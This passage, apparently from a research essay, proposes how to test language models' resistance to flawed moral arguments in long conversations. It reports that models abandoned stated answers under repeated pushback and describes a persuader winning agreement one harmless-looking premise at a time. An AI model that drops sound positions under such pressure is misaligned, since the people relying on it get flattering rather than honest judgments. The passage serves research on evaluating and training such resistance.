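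Both training and testing have to include sound arguments. A thoughtful person may reject a premise of a sound moral argument, so accepting the conclusion is not always the right response. Researchers should therefore ask the model to rate its agreement with the conclusion from 0 to 100, before and after it reads the sound and flawed versions of the argument. If the model judges arguments, its rating should shift more after the sound version than after the flawed one. A yes-or-no answer would miss most of this change.

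The conversations need to be much longer than four messages, because a four-message test can't show whether models would keep changing their answers at the same rate. Huang and colleagues report when models changed their answers in 19,075 conversations in which the models also stated their confidence. The first message overturned 42% of answers, the second 34% of those that remained, the third 10% and the fourth 5.6%. If the rate stayed at 5.6%, another 20 messages would overturn about 68% of the remaining answers, but if it halved with each message, they would overturn only about 5%.

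A longer conversation also lets a skilled persuader win agreement to one harmless-looking premise at a time and reveal the conclusion only at the end. Huang and colleagues' messages followed a fixed plan, so no persuader could do this or drop a weak point after the model noticed it. In a better test, the persuader would respond to what the model writes, and researchers would check the model's position after every message in a separate copy of the conversation, as Huang and colleagues did.

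A test would need at least four versions of each model: one left alone, one only instructed to judge arguments carefully, one trained on refuted arguments, and one trained on both refuted and sound arguments. The instructed version is essential because a single sentence of instruction produced most of the improvement in GPT-4o-mini. Researchers would need about 390 flawed arguments per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share that a model resists, and as many sound arguments to detect a similar change in acceptance.

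The models should also be current. All the models that Raza and colleagues and Huang and colleagues trained date from 2023 or 2024, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their study includes no frontier models. Newer models may resist more without this training, or may follow a chain of moral reasoning further before noticing the bad step. Outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only if its developer offers that service, so developers of the strongest models would have to run the training themselves or give independent researchers access.
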